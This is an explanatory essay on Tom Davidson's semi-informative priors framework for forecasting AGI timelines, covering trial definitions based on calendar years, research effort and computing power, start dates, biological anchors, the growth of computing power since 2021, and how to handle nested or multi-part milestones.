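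The simplest form of Fallenstein and Mennen's Pareto forecast also uses this formula. According to *New Paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of their work, they were forecasting when people would have a clear idea of how much further progress AGI required, not when AGI itself would arrive.

Gott's main argument for the formula is that we have no reason to think we are observing something at a special moment in its life, so we are equally likely to be at any point between its beginning and its end. There is a 50% chance that we are in the first half, in which case it will continue for at least as long as it has already lasted.

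Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, accepts this reasoning when the forecaster doesn't know how old the thing is, but argues that it fails once they know its age. The forecaster should then take their earlier beliefs about its total duration, rule out every duration shorter than its present age, and rescale the probabilities of the rest. The resulting forecast depends entirely on those earlier beliefs, and it matches Gott's formula only if they have a particular form.

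Caves's earlier paper of the same name, *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, uses the example of a 30-minute timer. Someone who finds it running and knows nothing else is equally likely to be at any point in the 30 minutes. If they then learn that it has been running for 20 minutes, they know that exactly ten remain, whereas Gott's formula would give it a 50% chance of running for at least another 20.

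Caves concludes that Gott's formula is appropriate only when the forecaster cannot identify any time scale for what is being forecast. In 1996, Gott predicted with 95% confidence that the Chicago White Sox, a baseball team that had last won the World Series in 1917, would next win it between 1999 and 5077. They won in 2005. Gott's formula gave a 10% chance of a win by then. He could have identified a time scale by assuming that each of 30 teams was equally likely to win each year, which would have given a 26% chance.

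Knowing the number of teams made success more likely than Gott's formula suggested. For AGI, Davidson's reference classes make success less likely than the formula suggests, because the central first-trial probability of 1/300 puts τ at about 300 years.

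## Counting research effort or computing power instead of years

Counting research effort or computing power instead of years can change a forecast a lot, because neither grows in proportion to time. Switching from years to months leaves the forecast the same, because it multiplies every stretch of time by 12. By contrast, the largest computation used to develop an AI system by 2020 was more than 10^17 times what one dollar would have bought in 1956, and most of that growth came late. Davidson's central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4% when a trial is a year, 8% when it is a fixed percentage increase in research, and 15% when it is a fixed percentage increase in computing power.

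The formula for one virtual success, m/(β + n + m), shows why. If research grows faster than the forecaster assumed when choosing β, the numbers of past failures (n) and future trials (m) increase, but the number of virtual failures (β) stays the same.

### A 1% increase in research

When measuring research effort, Davidson counts each 1% increase in the total researcher-years devoted to AI so far as one trial, where a researcher-year is one person's work for one year. Going from 1,000 researcher-years to 1,010 is one trial, and so is going from 100,000 to 101,000. The total cannot start at zero, because the first researcher-year would then contain infinitely many 1% increases. Davidson therefore assumes that some relevant work was done before 1956.

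The definition comes from a standard economic model of research, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L × A^φ

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a positive constant. Earlier discoveries make researchers more productive if the exponent φ is positive, and make new ideas harder to find if it is negative.

Davidson adds two assumptions. The first is that φ is less than 1. If φ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the growth rate of technology, but during the twentieth century the number of researchers grew exponentially while that growth rate stayed roughly constant. The second is that every 1% increase in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. The trial definition then follows in four steps.

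1. Dividing both sides by A^φ gives A^(−φ) × dA/dt = δL.
2. Summing over time turns the right side into δR, where R is the total number of researcher-years. The left side becomes A^(1 − φ)/(1 − φ).
3. Solving for A gives A = kR^m, where k is a constant and m = 1/(1 − φ).
4. A 1% increase in R therefore multiplies A by 1.01^m, however large R already is. If φ is 0.5, then m is 2 and A rises by 2.01%, which is two successive steps of 1%.

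So each 1% increase in research has the same chance of success. The forecaster doesn't need to know φ, because the first-trial probability applies directly to research.

The second assumption is easier to dispute than the first. One could instead suppose that equal absolute increases in A have equal chances of success. Davidson prefers percentages because they suit someone who doesn't even know the order of magnitude of the effort required. Impressive breakthroughs also don't seem to have become more frequent with each successive 1% of progress.

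### Why a plain researcher-year does not work

Counting each researcher-year as one trial would be simpler, but it fits the Jones model only if φ is exactly 1, which no evidence supports. It also produces strange forecasts when research grows exponentially.

Suppose AI research grows by 11% a year and a forecaster gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving in the first 100 years. If each researcher-year counts as one trial and the forecaster assumes one virtual success, the chance of AGI within 120 years is 73%. Almost half the probability falls in the last two of those decades, because they contain seven times as much research as the preceding century. Davidson considers such a spike unreasonable for someone deeply uncertain about how hard AGI is.

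Many years of failure would not make this forecaster more pessimistic either. Each year's research is a constant share of the growing total, so the annual chance of success settles at about 10% and would stay there even after a thousand years of failure.

Davidson also tried counting 1% increases in the number of researchers active in any one year. This definition of a trial allows for diminishing returns among people working at the same time, but not between one year and the next. The forecasts look plausible, but the definition has no simple connection to the Jones model.

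### From a chance per year to a chance per unit of research

A trial defined by research effort needs its own first-trial probability. Davidson derives it from the first-trial probability of 1/300 for calendar years, which came from reference classes, though one could instead estimate it from the number of researcher-years that past achievements took. Research in the reference-class fields was also growing, so a calendar year of work in them already included some growth.

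The forecaster chooses the new first-trial probability so that both trial definitions give the same forecast if AI research grows at a typical rate. Davidson takes 4.3% a year as typical, the average growth in the effective number of US researchers from 1930 to 2014. The forecaster then replaces this typical rate with AI's actual growth rate. Davidson uses 11%, based mainly on a 2019 finding in the AI Index, an annual statistical report, that the number of peer-reviewed AI papers had grown by 11.4% a year for two decades.

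- A year of 4.3% growth contains 4.23 increases of 1%, because 1.01 multiplied by itself 4.23 times is 1.043. The 299 virtual failures, which were years, become 299 × 4.23, or 1,265. The first-trial probability is 1/1,266.
- A year of 11% growth contains 10.49 increases of 1%. The 64 years to 2020 therefore hold 671 failures, and the next 16 years hold 168 trials.
- The chance of AGI by 2036 is 168/(1,265 + 671 + 168), or 8.0%.

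An easier method is to leave β at 299 and measure time in typical years, meaning years of 4.3% growth. Trials come about 2.5 times as fast as in a typical field, so the 64 past years count as 159 and the 16 future years as 40. The chance is 40/(299 + 159 + 40), which is again 8.0%.

The forecast nearly doubles rather than rising by a factor of 2.5, because faster growth adds past failures as well as future trials. The table shows the forecast for other growth rates.

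| Actual growth of AI research | Past failures, in typical years | Trials to 2036, in typical years | Chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 45 | 11 | 3.2% |
| 4.3% | 64 | 16 | 4.2% |
| 7% | 103 | 26 | 6.0% |
| 11% | 159 | 40 | 8.0% |
| 16% | 226 | 56 | 9.7% |
| 21% | 290 | 72 | 11% |

If growth is steady, the chance cannot exceed 20%, however fast the growth is. The 16 future years are a fifth of the 80 years from 1956 to 2036, and the virtual failures can only lower that share.

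Davidson found data supporting growth rates from 3% to 21%. The low figure came from the number of AI publications in the previous decade and the high one from attendance at the largest conferences. The typical rate is just as hard to estimate, because fields grow at very different speeds. Using 8.6%, the high end for individual fields, reduces the forecast from 8% to 5.1%. Davidson tried to avoid counting growth twice, which happens in this step if the forecaster already had a fast-growing field in mind when choosing 1/300.

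Changing the unit affects long-range forecasts even more. The number of AI researchers must eventually stop growing, after which each year adds a smaller and smaller percentage to the total research done. If research grows at 4.3% until the field is 150 years old and the number of researchers then stays constant, the chance that AGI takes more than 10,000 years is 51%, compared with 3% when calendar years are the trials.

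### A 1% increase in computing power

For computing power, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop a single AI system. Davidson would ideally count all the computation used in AI research, but that is harder to measure and forecast.

This trial requires a second bridging step, setting how many doublings of computation equal one doubling of research in effect. Davidson's central figure is five, based on an OpenAI study of ImageNet, a test of image recognition. Over seven years, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 44, or about 5.5 doublings. At 11% annual growth, total research would have doubled about once in that time.

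Research growing at 4.3% a year doubles every 16.5 years. A doubling of computation counts as a fifth of that, or 3.3 typical years, and a tenfold increase counts as about 11 typical years.

Davidson starts the count with the computation one dollar could buy in 1956. By 2020, the price of computation had fallen by a factor of 10^11, and spending on the largest system had reached about $4.6 million, the estimated cost of training GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. Together, the lower price and higher spending amount to 17.7 tenfold increases in computation, or 193 typical years of failure.

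For 2036, Davidson assumes the price will fall by another factor of 100. Spending on the largest training run rises to $100 million in the low case and $100 billion in the high case. (The table of results for the high case is mistakenly headed "$100 million".) The table below compares the results, with 299 virtual failures throughout and all trials in typical years.

| Trial | Past failures | Trials to 2036 | Chance by 2036 |
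|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 64 | 16 | 4.2% |
| 1% more research, growing at 11% a year | 159 | 40 | 8.0% |
| 1% more computation, low spending | 193 | 37 | 6.9% |
| 1% more computation, high spending | 193 | 69 | 12% |

The low-spending forecast is lower than the one based on research effort, even though computation grew enormously before 2020. That growth counts as failed trials, and much less growth remains in the low-spending case.

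The exchange rate of five is a rough guess. The two forecasts rise to 13% and 22% if one doubling of research is worth only one doubling of computation, and fall to 4.4% and 8.1% if it is worth ten. Davidson thinks the ImageNet result may understate the value of research, because researchers also contribute in ways the test doesn't capture, such as inventing new kinds of system.

### When to start counting

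Davidson compares several start dates, here with calendar years as trials.

| Start date | Reason for choosing it | First-trial probability 1/100 | First-trial probability 1/300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable | 12% | 4.8% |
| 1956 | The Dartmouth conference | 8.9% | 4.2% |
| 1945 | First digital computer | 8.4% | 4.1% |
| 1650 | Philosophers began trying to represent rational thought with symbols | 3.3% | 2.3% |
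| 5000 BC | People have always tried to automate their work | 0.22% | 0.22% |

Here "affordable" means that $1 billion would buy machines that perform 10^15 operations per second, an estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain.

Davidson weights each year when counting trials, because a year in the Bronze Age was a worse opportunity to develop AGI than 2019. Without weights, starting in 5000 BC would count 7,000 failures, which would make AGI seem hopeless for any reasonable first-trial probability. The weights are set so that the years from 1956 to 2020 average 1. The period from 5000 BC to 1956 is then worth 168 trials if weighted by world population, 220 if weighted by economic growth, and 139 if weighted by technological progress, measured by growth in French income per person.

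With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the chance of AGI by 2036 is then between 4% and 5% instead of 0.22%. Even Laplace's rule gives tolerable answers when years are weighted by population. Someone who started with a chance of 1/2 in 5000 BC would, by 1956, give the next trial a 1/170 chance of success, which is within Davidson's preferred range.

The start date matters more when trials come quickly, because there are more failures to include or leave out. For researcher trials, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises Davidson's central estimate from 8% to 10% and the high estimate from 15% to 25%.

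### Biological anchors

A late start is also the main reason the estimate for computing power reaches 15%. Davidson uses biology, rather than the exchange rate between research and computation, to guess how much computation AGI might need. The guesses rely on his colleague Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power and his colleague Ajeya Cotra's estimate of the computation that evolution performed.

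The lifetime anchor is the amount of computation a human brain performs from birth to age 30. That period lasts about 10^9 seconds, so at 10^15 operations per second the total is 10^24. Under this anchor, AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by the time someone develops a system with that much computation. The count of failures still begins in 1956.

The evolutionary anchor is the computation in the nervous systems of all the animals in our evolutionary past, about 10^41 operations. Davidson again assumes a 50% chance of AGI by the time computation reaches that amount, but starts counting only at 10^21 operations. That is enough to run a system as powerful as a brain for two weeks, which he takes as the minimum developers would need to test it and fix its faults.

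There are 20 tenfold increases between 10^21 and 10^41, so β is 20 when a trial is a tenfold increase. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10^23 operations, which is 2.5 tenfold increases above 10^21. The low-spending case adds another 3.3 by 2036, which gives a probability of 3.3/(20 + 2.5 + 3.3), or 13%.

A third method uses a log-uniform distribution. It spreads 80% of the probability evenly over the tenfold increases between 10^21 and 10^41 and assigns the other 20% to larger amounts.

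| Method | Low spending | High spending |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange rate of five doublings | 6.9% | 12% |
| Lifetime anchor | 8.9% | 16% |
| Evolutionary anchor | 13% | 22% |
| Log-uniform distribution | 15% | 29% |

The evolutionary anchor requires 10^17 times as much computation as the lifetime anchor for a 50% chance of AGI, but it forecasts a higher probability of AGI. GPT-3 used nearly enough computation to reach the lifetime anchor's 50% point without producing AGI, which is strong evidence that the lifetime anchor was too optimistic. Under the evolutionary anchor, nearly all earlier systems were too small to count as failures.

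Davidson averages the four methods and the two spending cases with equal weights and gets 15%, so half of the weight goes to methods with a late start. Without the biological methods, the average would have been 9.5%. Davidson later lowers the 15% to 13% to allow for the possibility of half a virtual success.

The biological methods fit awkwardly with the rest of the model, because its hypothetical forecaster, isolated since 1956, was not supposed to reason about how AGI might work or how much computation it needs. Davidson concedes that the anchors are somewhat against the spirit of the project and doesn't literally believe any of them, but included them because they led to broadly similar conclusions.

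### Averaging over trial definitions

No argument shows that one trial definition is best. Definitions based on research effort or computing power use more information than one based on calendar time, but they also require more speculation. Davidson considers these two points about equally strong and gives each definition a third of the weight. The three estimates are 4%, 8% and 13%, which average to about 8%.

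A plain average ignores how well each definition fits the record of failures. AGI had not arrived by 2020, so a definition that made it likely by then should lose weight relative to one that made it unlikely. Davidson at first thought this adjustment was optional and perhaps a mistake, but changed his mind after working through an example like the following.

A button either makes a sound on half of all presses or never makes one, and the two possibilities are equally likely. The first press therefore has a 25% chance of making a sound. Someone who doesn't update these probabilities after silent presses will also give 25% to the second press and to the third. The chance of at least one sound in three presses would then be 1 − 0.75³, or 58%. But this contradicts the same person's belief that there is a 50% chance the button never makes a sound, which limits the chance of hearing one to 50%.

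The weights have to change after each silent press. The probability that the button works falls from 1/2 to 1/3 after one silent press and to 1/5 after two. The three presses then have chances of 1/4, 1/6 and 1/10 of making a sound, which combine to 44%. Multiplying the 1/2 chance that the button works by the 7/8 chance that a working button makes a sound within three presses gives the same result.

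To update the weights on the trial definitions, the forecaster multiplies each definition's starting weight by the probability of no AGI by 2020 under that definition, then rescales the weights to add up to 100%. The table starts with equal weights. For computation, it uses the exchange rate of five and spending of $1 billion in 2036.

| Trial | Probability of no AGI by 2020 | Weight in 2020 | Chance by 2036 |
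|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 82% | 40% | 4.2% |
| 1% more research | 65% | 31% | 8.0% |
| 1% more computation | 61% | 29% | 8.8% |

Updating the weights lowers the combined forecast only from 7.0% to 6.7%, because none of the three definitions made AGI very likely by 2020. Updating matters more when a definition did make AGI very likely by then. In one of Davidson's examples, the forecaster gives half the weight to calendar years and half to computation, and assumes that one doubling of research is worth only one doubling of computation. Updating lowers the weight on computation from 50% to 23%, and the forecast for 2036 from 13% to 8.3%. Definitions with a late start lose little weight or gain some, because they include few failures.

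For his final central estimate, Davidson gives 30% of the starting weight to each of the three kinds of trial and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He assumes spending of $1 billion in 2036. After updating, he puts the chance of AGI by 2036 at 7.5%, which he rounds to 8%.

The evolutionary anchor, the most speculative input, has only 15% of the starting weight but contributes almost two-fifths of this probability. Dropping it and sharing its weight proportionally among the others would lower the forecast to about 5.5%. Averaging treats research and computation as rival explanations of progress, although AI needs both. Davidson suggests defining a trial as a percentage increase in some combination of the two, but leaves that for future work.

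### The growth of computing power since 2021

The calculations for computing power also depend on forecasts of spending and prices, some of which developers have already overtaken. The table's amounts of computation for 2036 follow from Davidson's assumptions about both.

| | Largest training run, in operations | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | $4.6 million |
| Low assumption for 2036 | 6.5 × 10^26 | $100 million |
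| Central assumption for 2036 | 6.5 × 10^27 | $1 billion |
| High assumption for 2036 | 6.5 × 10^29 | $100 billion |
| Known record as of 2026 | 5 × 10^26 | Hundreds of millions of dollars |

xAI's Grok 4 model has the largest training run in Epoch AI's records, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, which is three-quarters of the low assumption for 2036. It already held the record in September 2025, according to the background to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a forecasting question about when someone would pass 10^27 operations. Developers often keep their exact figures secret, so the true record may be higher.

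Spending has already passed the low assumption. Epoch AI estimates that the most advanced models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, with the price of the hardware spread over the time a run takes. *The price of the frontier*, Poleg's chart of the same estimates up to July 2026, shows that the cost of the most expensive run has risen about tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023. If the trend continues, Epoch AI expects the largest runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027, nine years before the date in Davidson's central assumption.

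The price of computation has also fallen faster than Davidson assumed. Davidson's hundredfold fall over 16 years means that a dollar buys 33% more computation each year. For AI chips, Epoch AI estimates that the figure has been about 49% a year since 2023, as Heffernan reports in *The 2030 Compute Landscape*. Even so, Epoch AI found that most of the growth in training computation since 2010 has come from higher spending.

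The computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's figures from November 2026. At that rate, the largest run would reach the central assumption for 2036 about a year and a half after Grok 4, and the high assumption about four and a half years after it. Growth may slow before then because about a third of it since 2018 has come from longer training runs, and Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile. Leading systems should reach that limit around 2027.

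The largest run is also a less reliable measure of progress than it seemed in 2021. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computation than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, and achieved the improvement mainly by training a smaller model further. GPT-5 was one of the best models when it came out, but under Davidson's definition it did not count as a trial because it set no record for computation. The total computing power available for AI may be a better guide. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

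Faster growth can also lower the forecast for 2036, because more of the trials have already failed. Almost all the trials that Davidson's low case expected by 2036 had taken place by the time of Grok 4, and none produced AGI. At the exchange rate of five, the failures now amount to 228 typical years instead of 193. If the largest run still reaches the high assumption in 2036, the remaining chance of AGI by then is about 6%, half of the 12% that the same assumption gave in 2020.

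This calculation leaves out the reason for the growth. Davidson thought that spending $100 billion on one run would be plausible only if earlier systems had proved promising and profitable, so rapid growth in spending is a sign of progress. The model counts the extra computation as failed trials without accounting for the improvements that led companies to pay for it. Davidson acknowledged the same drawback in the researcher trials, where a rush of people into the field suggests that earlier work went well.

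## Changing the milestone within the model

All the AGI forecasts so far have used the same definition of AGI. In an appendix, Davidson asks whether the method would have given similar forecasts for a grandmaster-level chess program or for superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). Davidson accepts that similar forecasts would be a problem.

The formula m/(β + n + m) has no term for the milestone, so two milestones get different forecasts only if the forecaster gives them different inputs. Davidson thinks one could in principle use the same framework to forecast a socialist revolution in the United States.

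### Which inputs a new definition changes

Redefining the milestone first changes which of the four reference classes are relevant. A chess program would not transform work and society, so the class of such transformations does not apply to it, nor does the upper limit of 1/130 derived from that class. Davidson thinks the class of ambitious technologies that a serious field is trying to build is less relevant to superintelligence than to AGI. That class supplied the lower limit of 1/3000 and the estimate of 1/300, so without it a forecaster could more easily defend a much smaller first-trial probability.

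Changing the milestone can also change the probability that it is impossible. The human brain shows that general intelligence can exist, but there is no such example of superintelligence. A forecaster might therefore raise the initial probability of impossibility from 20% for AGI to 50% for superintelligence. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 in both cases, the chance of success by 2036 falls from 3.2% to 1.9%.

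The start date matters most for old ambitions such as turning lead into gold. Davidson points out that very few people now work on that problem, so a forecaster who counts research effort would also expect few trials in the coming decades.

### Small changes of wording

These examples involve very different milestones. Davidson admits that the method's forecast may not change if the definition of AGI becomes slightly easier or harder to meet, because the inputs come from subjective judgements about vague concepts. Even for large changes, how to adjust the inputs is highly subjective. Epoch AI lists this insensitivity among the framework's main weaknesses.

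Giving two versions of a milestone the same probability can be a serious mistake. Suppose we drop the cost clause from Davidson's definition of AGI, and the first system to qualify costs a thousand times as much as a human. At the rate Davidson expected computation to get cheaper, a thousandfold fall in cost takes 24 years, so if nothing else improves, the cheap version arrives 24 years after the expensive one. Anyone who accepted these assumptions and knew that the expensive version did not exist in 2020 could rule out the cheap version by 2036. But both versions are ambitious technologies that a serious field is pursuing, so a forecaster who relied on that reference class might well give each a first-trial probability of 1/300 and a 4.2% chance of arriving by 2036.

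The same coarseness affects other technologies. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, the forum post that announced Davidson's work, said that the same starting belief should suit any technology in the same reference classes, such as mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and accurate forecasts more than ten years ahead. Davidson agreed that the framework applies to things other than AGI.

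On the other hand, a forecaster who adjusted the forecast for every change of wording would be suggesting they know more than they do. If a new clause makes the milestone 10% harder, so that β rises from 300 to 330, the chance of reaching it by 2036 falls from 4.2% to 3.9%. Reasonable people could differ about the first-trial probability by a factor of three, which changes the forecast far more. A β of 100 gives 8.9% and a β of 900 gives 1.6%. Someone who doesn't know how AGI will be built also can't tell which clause of the definition will be the hardest to satisfy.

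A commenter on Epoch AI's explanation raised the possibility that AGI is a matter of degree. If so, a definition marks one point on a continuous scale. Moving that point slightly makes little difference to the date if progress is fast, but could delay it by decades if progress is slow.

Humility justifies giving only a rough forecast for either definition, but it doesn't justify giving the same forecast for both. A forecaster who doesn't know how much harder the cost clause makes AGI to achieve still knows that the clause can't make it easier.

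### Nested milestones

Two milestones are nested if reaching the harder one entails having reached the easier one, as with AGI defined with and without the cost clause. The harder milestone can never be more likely than the easier one to be reached by a given date, because every way of reaching the harder one also reaches the easier one. Some answers in expert surveys break this rule or seem to.

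A forecaster has to check the written definitions before applying the rule. A superintelligent system that cost a thousand times as much as a human would not meet Davidson's definition of AGI, even though superintelligence sounds harder to achieve. AGI also does not strictly entail a chess program of grandmaster strength, because Davidson requires it to match humans only at "virtually any" cognitive task, and chess could be an exception.

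If both milestones have one virtual success and the same start date, the rule requires the harder milestone's β to be at least as large as the easier one's. Doubling β halves the odds of success for every period and doubles the median.

| Period | β = 300 | β = 600 |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 years | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| First 50 years | 14% | 7.7% |
| First 100 years | 25% | 14% |
| First 300 years | 50% | 33% |

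Doubling β roughly halves the probability only while the probability is small. Past failures also weaken the effect, because after n failures the odds of success in the next m trials are m/(β + n). For the 16 years after 2020, raising β from 300 to 600 lowers the chance of success from 4.2% to 2.4%. Raising β from 50 to 100 lowers the chance only from 12% to 8.9%.

The rule does not determine how much larger β should be, but a forecaster can choose it by estimating a conditional probability. Suppose the forecaster gives the easier milestone a 25% chance within 100 years and, if that happens, gives the harder milestone a 60% chance within the same 100 years. The harder milestone then has a 15% chance overall, which makes its β about 567. This method cannot break the rule at the 100-year date, because no conditional probability can exceed 100%.

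The curves can still cross at other dates if the forecaster uses different numbers of virtual successes for the two milestones. For example, an easier milestone might have a first-trial probability of 1/100 and half a virtual success, and a harder one 1/150 and one virtual success. The harder milestone is then less likely within 100 years (40% against 43%) but more likely within 500 (77% against 70%). Both numbers of virtual successes are within Davidson's preferred range. Using the same number for both milestones prevents the crossing.

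### Nested forecasts after years of failure

Two forecasts can obey the rule at first and break it later. For example, if the definitions are nested, a forecaster might use a β of 300 for both AGI and superintelligence, but start counting failures in 1956 for AGI and in 2000 for superintelligence. As of 1956, superintelligence is no more likely than AGI by any date. By 2020, however, the forecaster has counted 64 failures for AGI and only 20 for superintelligence, so the formula gives AGI a 4.2% chance by 2036 and superintelligence a 4.8% chance.

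Allowing for impossibility can also make the harder of two nested milestones seem more likely than the easier one. Suppose each has a 20% chance of being impossible. If they are possible, the easier has a first-trial probability of 1/10 and the harder 1/100. After 64 failures, the easier one has a 5.9% chance of being reached by 2036 and the harder one 6.3%, according to Davidson's figures. This happens because the failures raise the probability of impossibility much more for the supposedly easy milestone.

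Davidson gives a more extreme case in a reply to a comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*. If the remaining 80% goes to Laplace's rule, the probability that AGI is impossible rises above 90% by 2020, and the chance of AGI by 2036 drops below 2%. So expecting a milestone to be easier can lower the forecast when the milestone might be impossible.

The rule breaks in these cases because the forecaster calculates each milestone separately. The calculation for the harder milestone includes failures to reach it but leaves out the fact that nobody has reached the easier one either. This matters because if the easier milestone is impossible, so is the harder one. At a minimum, a forecaster can lower the harder milestone's forecast to the easier one's, but it is better to model the two together.

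### Milestones with several parts

Sometimes a new definition adds a separate requirement. Davidson gives the example of forecasting that by 2036 we will have a unified theory of physics, a person on Mars and a building more than a kilometre tall. These achievements have little to do with each other, so it is natural to estimate their probabilities separately and multiply them. Many definitions of AGI can also be read as lists, either of jobs to automate, such as driving, teaching and consulting, or of human abilities to match, such as vision, language, planning and social skills.

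In Davidson's conjunctive model, each part has its own beta-geometric forecast, the parts are independent, and the milestone is reached when the last part is finished. In the next table, every part has a first-trial probability of 1/100. The last column assumes only that at least one part was unfinished in 2020.

| Parts | Chance within the first 100 years | Chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 8.9% |
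| 2 | 25% | 5.4% |
| 3 | 13% | 3.1% |

More parts make success less likely. But Davidson also compares models after adjusting the parts to keep the chance of success within the first 100 years at about 25%, and this comparison seems to show the opposite.

| Parts | First-trial probability of each part | Chance within the first 10 years | Chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/300 | 3.2% | 4.2% |
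| 2 | 1/100 | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| 100 | About 2/5 | Almost zero | 6.9% |

The two-part milestone appears in both tables, with a 5.4% chance by 2036. That is lower than the 8.9% for either part alone, because both parts have to succeed. It is higher than the 4.2% for a one-part milestone with the same 25% chance over 100 years, because two parts are very unlikely to be finished in the first few years, which leaves more of the 25% for later decades. Adding parts makes the milestone harder in the first table, but in the second each part is made easier to compensate, so only the timing changes.

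Which comparison to use depends on why the number of parts has changed. If a new definition adds a requirement, the forecaster should keep the estimates for the existing parts and accept a lower total. If the definition is the same and the forecaster has only noticed that it contains several parts, the total should stay fixed, provided the original estimate already allowed for them. Davidson's estimate did allow for them. The historical projects it was based on probably also had several parts, and Davidson chose a figure as low as 1/300 partly in the belief that AGI has unusually many.

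Epoch AI notes that the conjunctive model relaxes the assumption that the chance of success is constant. The yearly chance starts very low, rises for some decades and then slowly declines. If the total chance over 100 years is held fixed, the yearly chance overtakes that of the one-part model after 25 to 50 years, even with 1,000 parts. Davidson's sequential model, in which at most one step can be finished each year, keeps the yearly chance low for longer. With ten steps, it overtakes the one-part model after about 50 years. Davidson would not accept a version with so many steps that AGI could not have arrived by 2020, because nobody in 1956 had good grounds to rule that out.

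### How independence affects the result

The parts of a real milestone are rarely independent. If two parts each have a 50% chance of being solved within a century, the chance that both are solved is 25% if they are unrelated and 50% if one method would solve both. If progress on one part helps with the other, the chance is between 25% and 50%. Davidson calls full independence fairly unrealistic, but points out that the conjunctive model is still an improvement if just two parts are roughly independent.

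If a milestone's parts are independent, a tiny change in wording can have a large effect on the forecast. For example, if a milestone requires ten equally difficult abilities and has a 25% chance of being reached within 100 years, each ability has an 87% chance. If any nine of the ten are enough, the chance of reaching the milestone rises to 62%. A phrase such as "virtually any" could make this difference, and a forecaster who estimated the whole milestone from reference classes would probably not notice it. But if one breakthrough would deliver all ten abilities, the change in wording would make no difference.

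### When several parts are known to be unsolved

Davidson's forecasts for 2036 assume only that the milestone as a whole is unfinished. Knowing that several parts remain can greatly lower the forecast. The next table applies Laplace's rule to each part and assumes that all of them are still unsolved after 64 years of work.

| Parts still unsolved in 2020 | Chance of finishing all by 2036 | Chance of finishing all by 2120 |
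|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 61% |
| 2 | 4% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 22% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 8% |

Even with this optimistic rule, the chance by 2036 is below 1% if three parts are unsolved. Sixty-four failures suggest that each part is hard, and all three must be solved within the same 16 years. The forecasts for 2120 fall less steeply because they allow a century.

This model treats the parts as independent, so the number already solved doesn't affect the chance of solving the rest. If a milestone began with 1,000 parts and researchers have solved 997 of them, the last three still have a 0.8% chance of all being solved by 2036, even though most people would take 997 successes as a sign that the field is good at solving such problems. Davidson uses this example to show how aggressive the independence assumption is.

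The forecast also depends on how long researchers have worked on each part. If they have worked on the last three parts for only five years, Laplace's rule gives a 38% chance of finishing all three in the next 16 years. A forecaster who discovers a new obstacle should therefore count failures from when people started working on it, which may be later than the founding of the field.

Davidson's forecaster gives the two-part milestone a 5.4% chance by 2036 without knowing which parts are already done, and that information would change the forecast considerably. Given that the milestone was unfinished in 2020, there is a 56% chance that one part remained and a 44% chance that both did. The chance of finishing by 2036 is 8.9% if one part remained and 0.8% if both did. The 5.4% is the weighted average of these two figures, and someone who could see which parts were done would use one of them instead.

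### Forecasting the easier milestone and adding a gap

For nested milestones, a forecaster can first estimate when the easier one will be reached and then estimate how much longer the harder one will take. Some published AI forecasts use this method. It never places the harder milestone before the easier one, because the gap between them cannot be negative.

In an invented example, the easier milestone is a robot that can cook every dish in a particular cookbook in its own laboratory kitchen. The harder one is a robot that can do so in any kitchen, including the laboratory's. For the easier milestone, virtual and real failures add up to 90 years, so the chance of success within the next n years is n/(90 + n). The forecaster gives a 50% chance that the gap between the two milestones will be ten years, a 30% chance that it will be 20, and a 20% chance that it will be more than 50.

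The harder milestone is reached within 30 years if the laboratory robot succeeds within 20 years and the gap is ten years, or if the robot succeeds within ten years and the gap is 20 years. The total chance is 0.5 × 18.2% + 0.3 × 10%, or 12%. The table compares the gap method's results with a single beta-geometric curve for the harder milestone, chosen to match them at 50 years.

| Years from now | Laboratory kitchen | Any kitchen, gap method | Any kitchen, single curve |
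|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0% | 6% |
| 20 | 18% | 5% | 11% |
| 30 | 25% | 12% | 15% |
| 50 | 36% | 23% | 23% |

The two methods differ most in the near term. No beta-geometric curve can match all the gap method's figures, because the yearly chance of reaching the milestone is always highest at the start of such a curve. This shape is plainly wrong for a milestone with an obvious forerunner.

The gap method also updates the forecast sensibly when new evidence arrives. If the laboratory robot succeeds tomorrow, the chance that a robot will cook in any kitchen within 20 years rises from 5% to 80%. If ten years pass without a laboratory success, the chance of reaching the harder milestone by the original 20-year date falls to zero. The single curve does not distinguish these cases, because it reflects only that the harder milestone has not been reached.

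Estimating the gap between a first success and widespread use requires its own reference classes. The entries for steam engines and computers in Davidson's list of historical achievements are a poor guide to a first success, but they suit this purpose well. A forecaster adding widespread use to a milestone's definition could start from their figures of 148 and 70 years.

The time taken to reach the easier milestone may also be evidence about the gap between it and the harder one. Suppose the forecaster thinks robotics is equally likely to be a fast field or a slow one. In a fast field, the laboratory robot has a 40% chance of succeeding within ten years, and the harder milestone then has an 80% chance of following within another ten. In a slow field, those chances are 10% and 20%. Initially, the chance of a gap of ten years or less is 50%. If the laboratory robot succeeds within ten years,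 the probability that the field is fast rises to 80%, so the forecaster should raise the chance of a short gap to 68%.

One of Davidson's academic reviewers raised a related problem. If AGI needs three sequential breakthroughs, the forecaster has to set the model's parameters again after each one.

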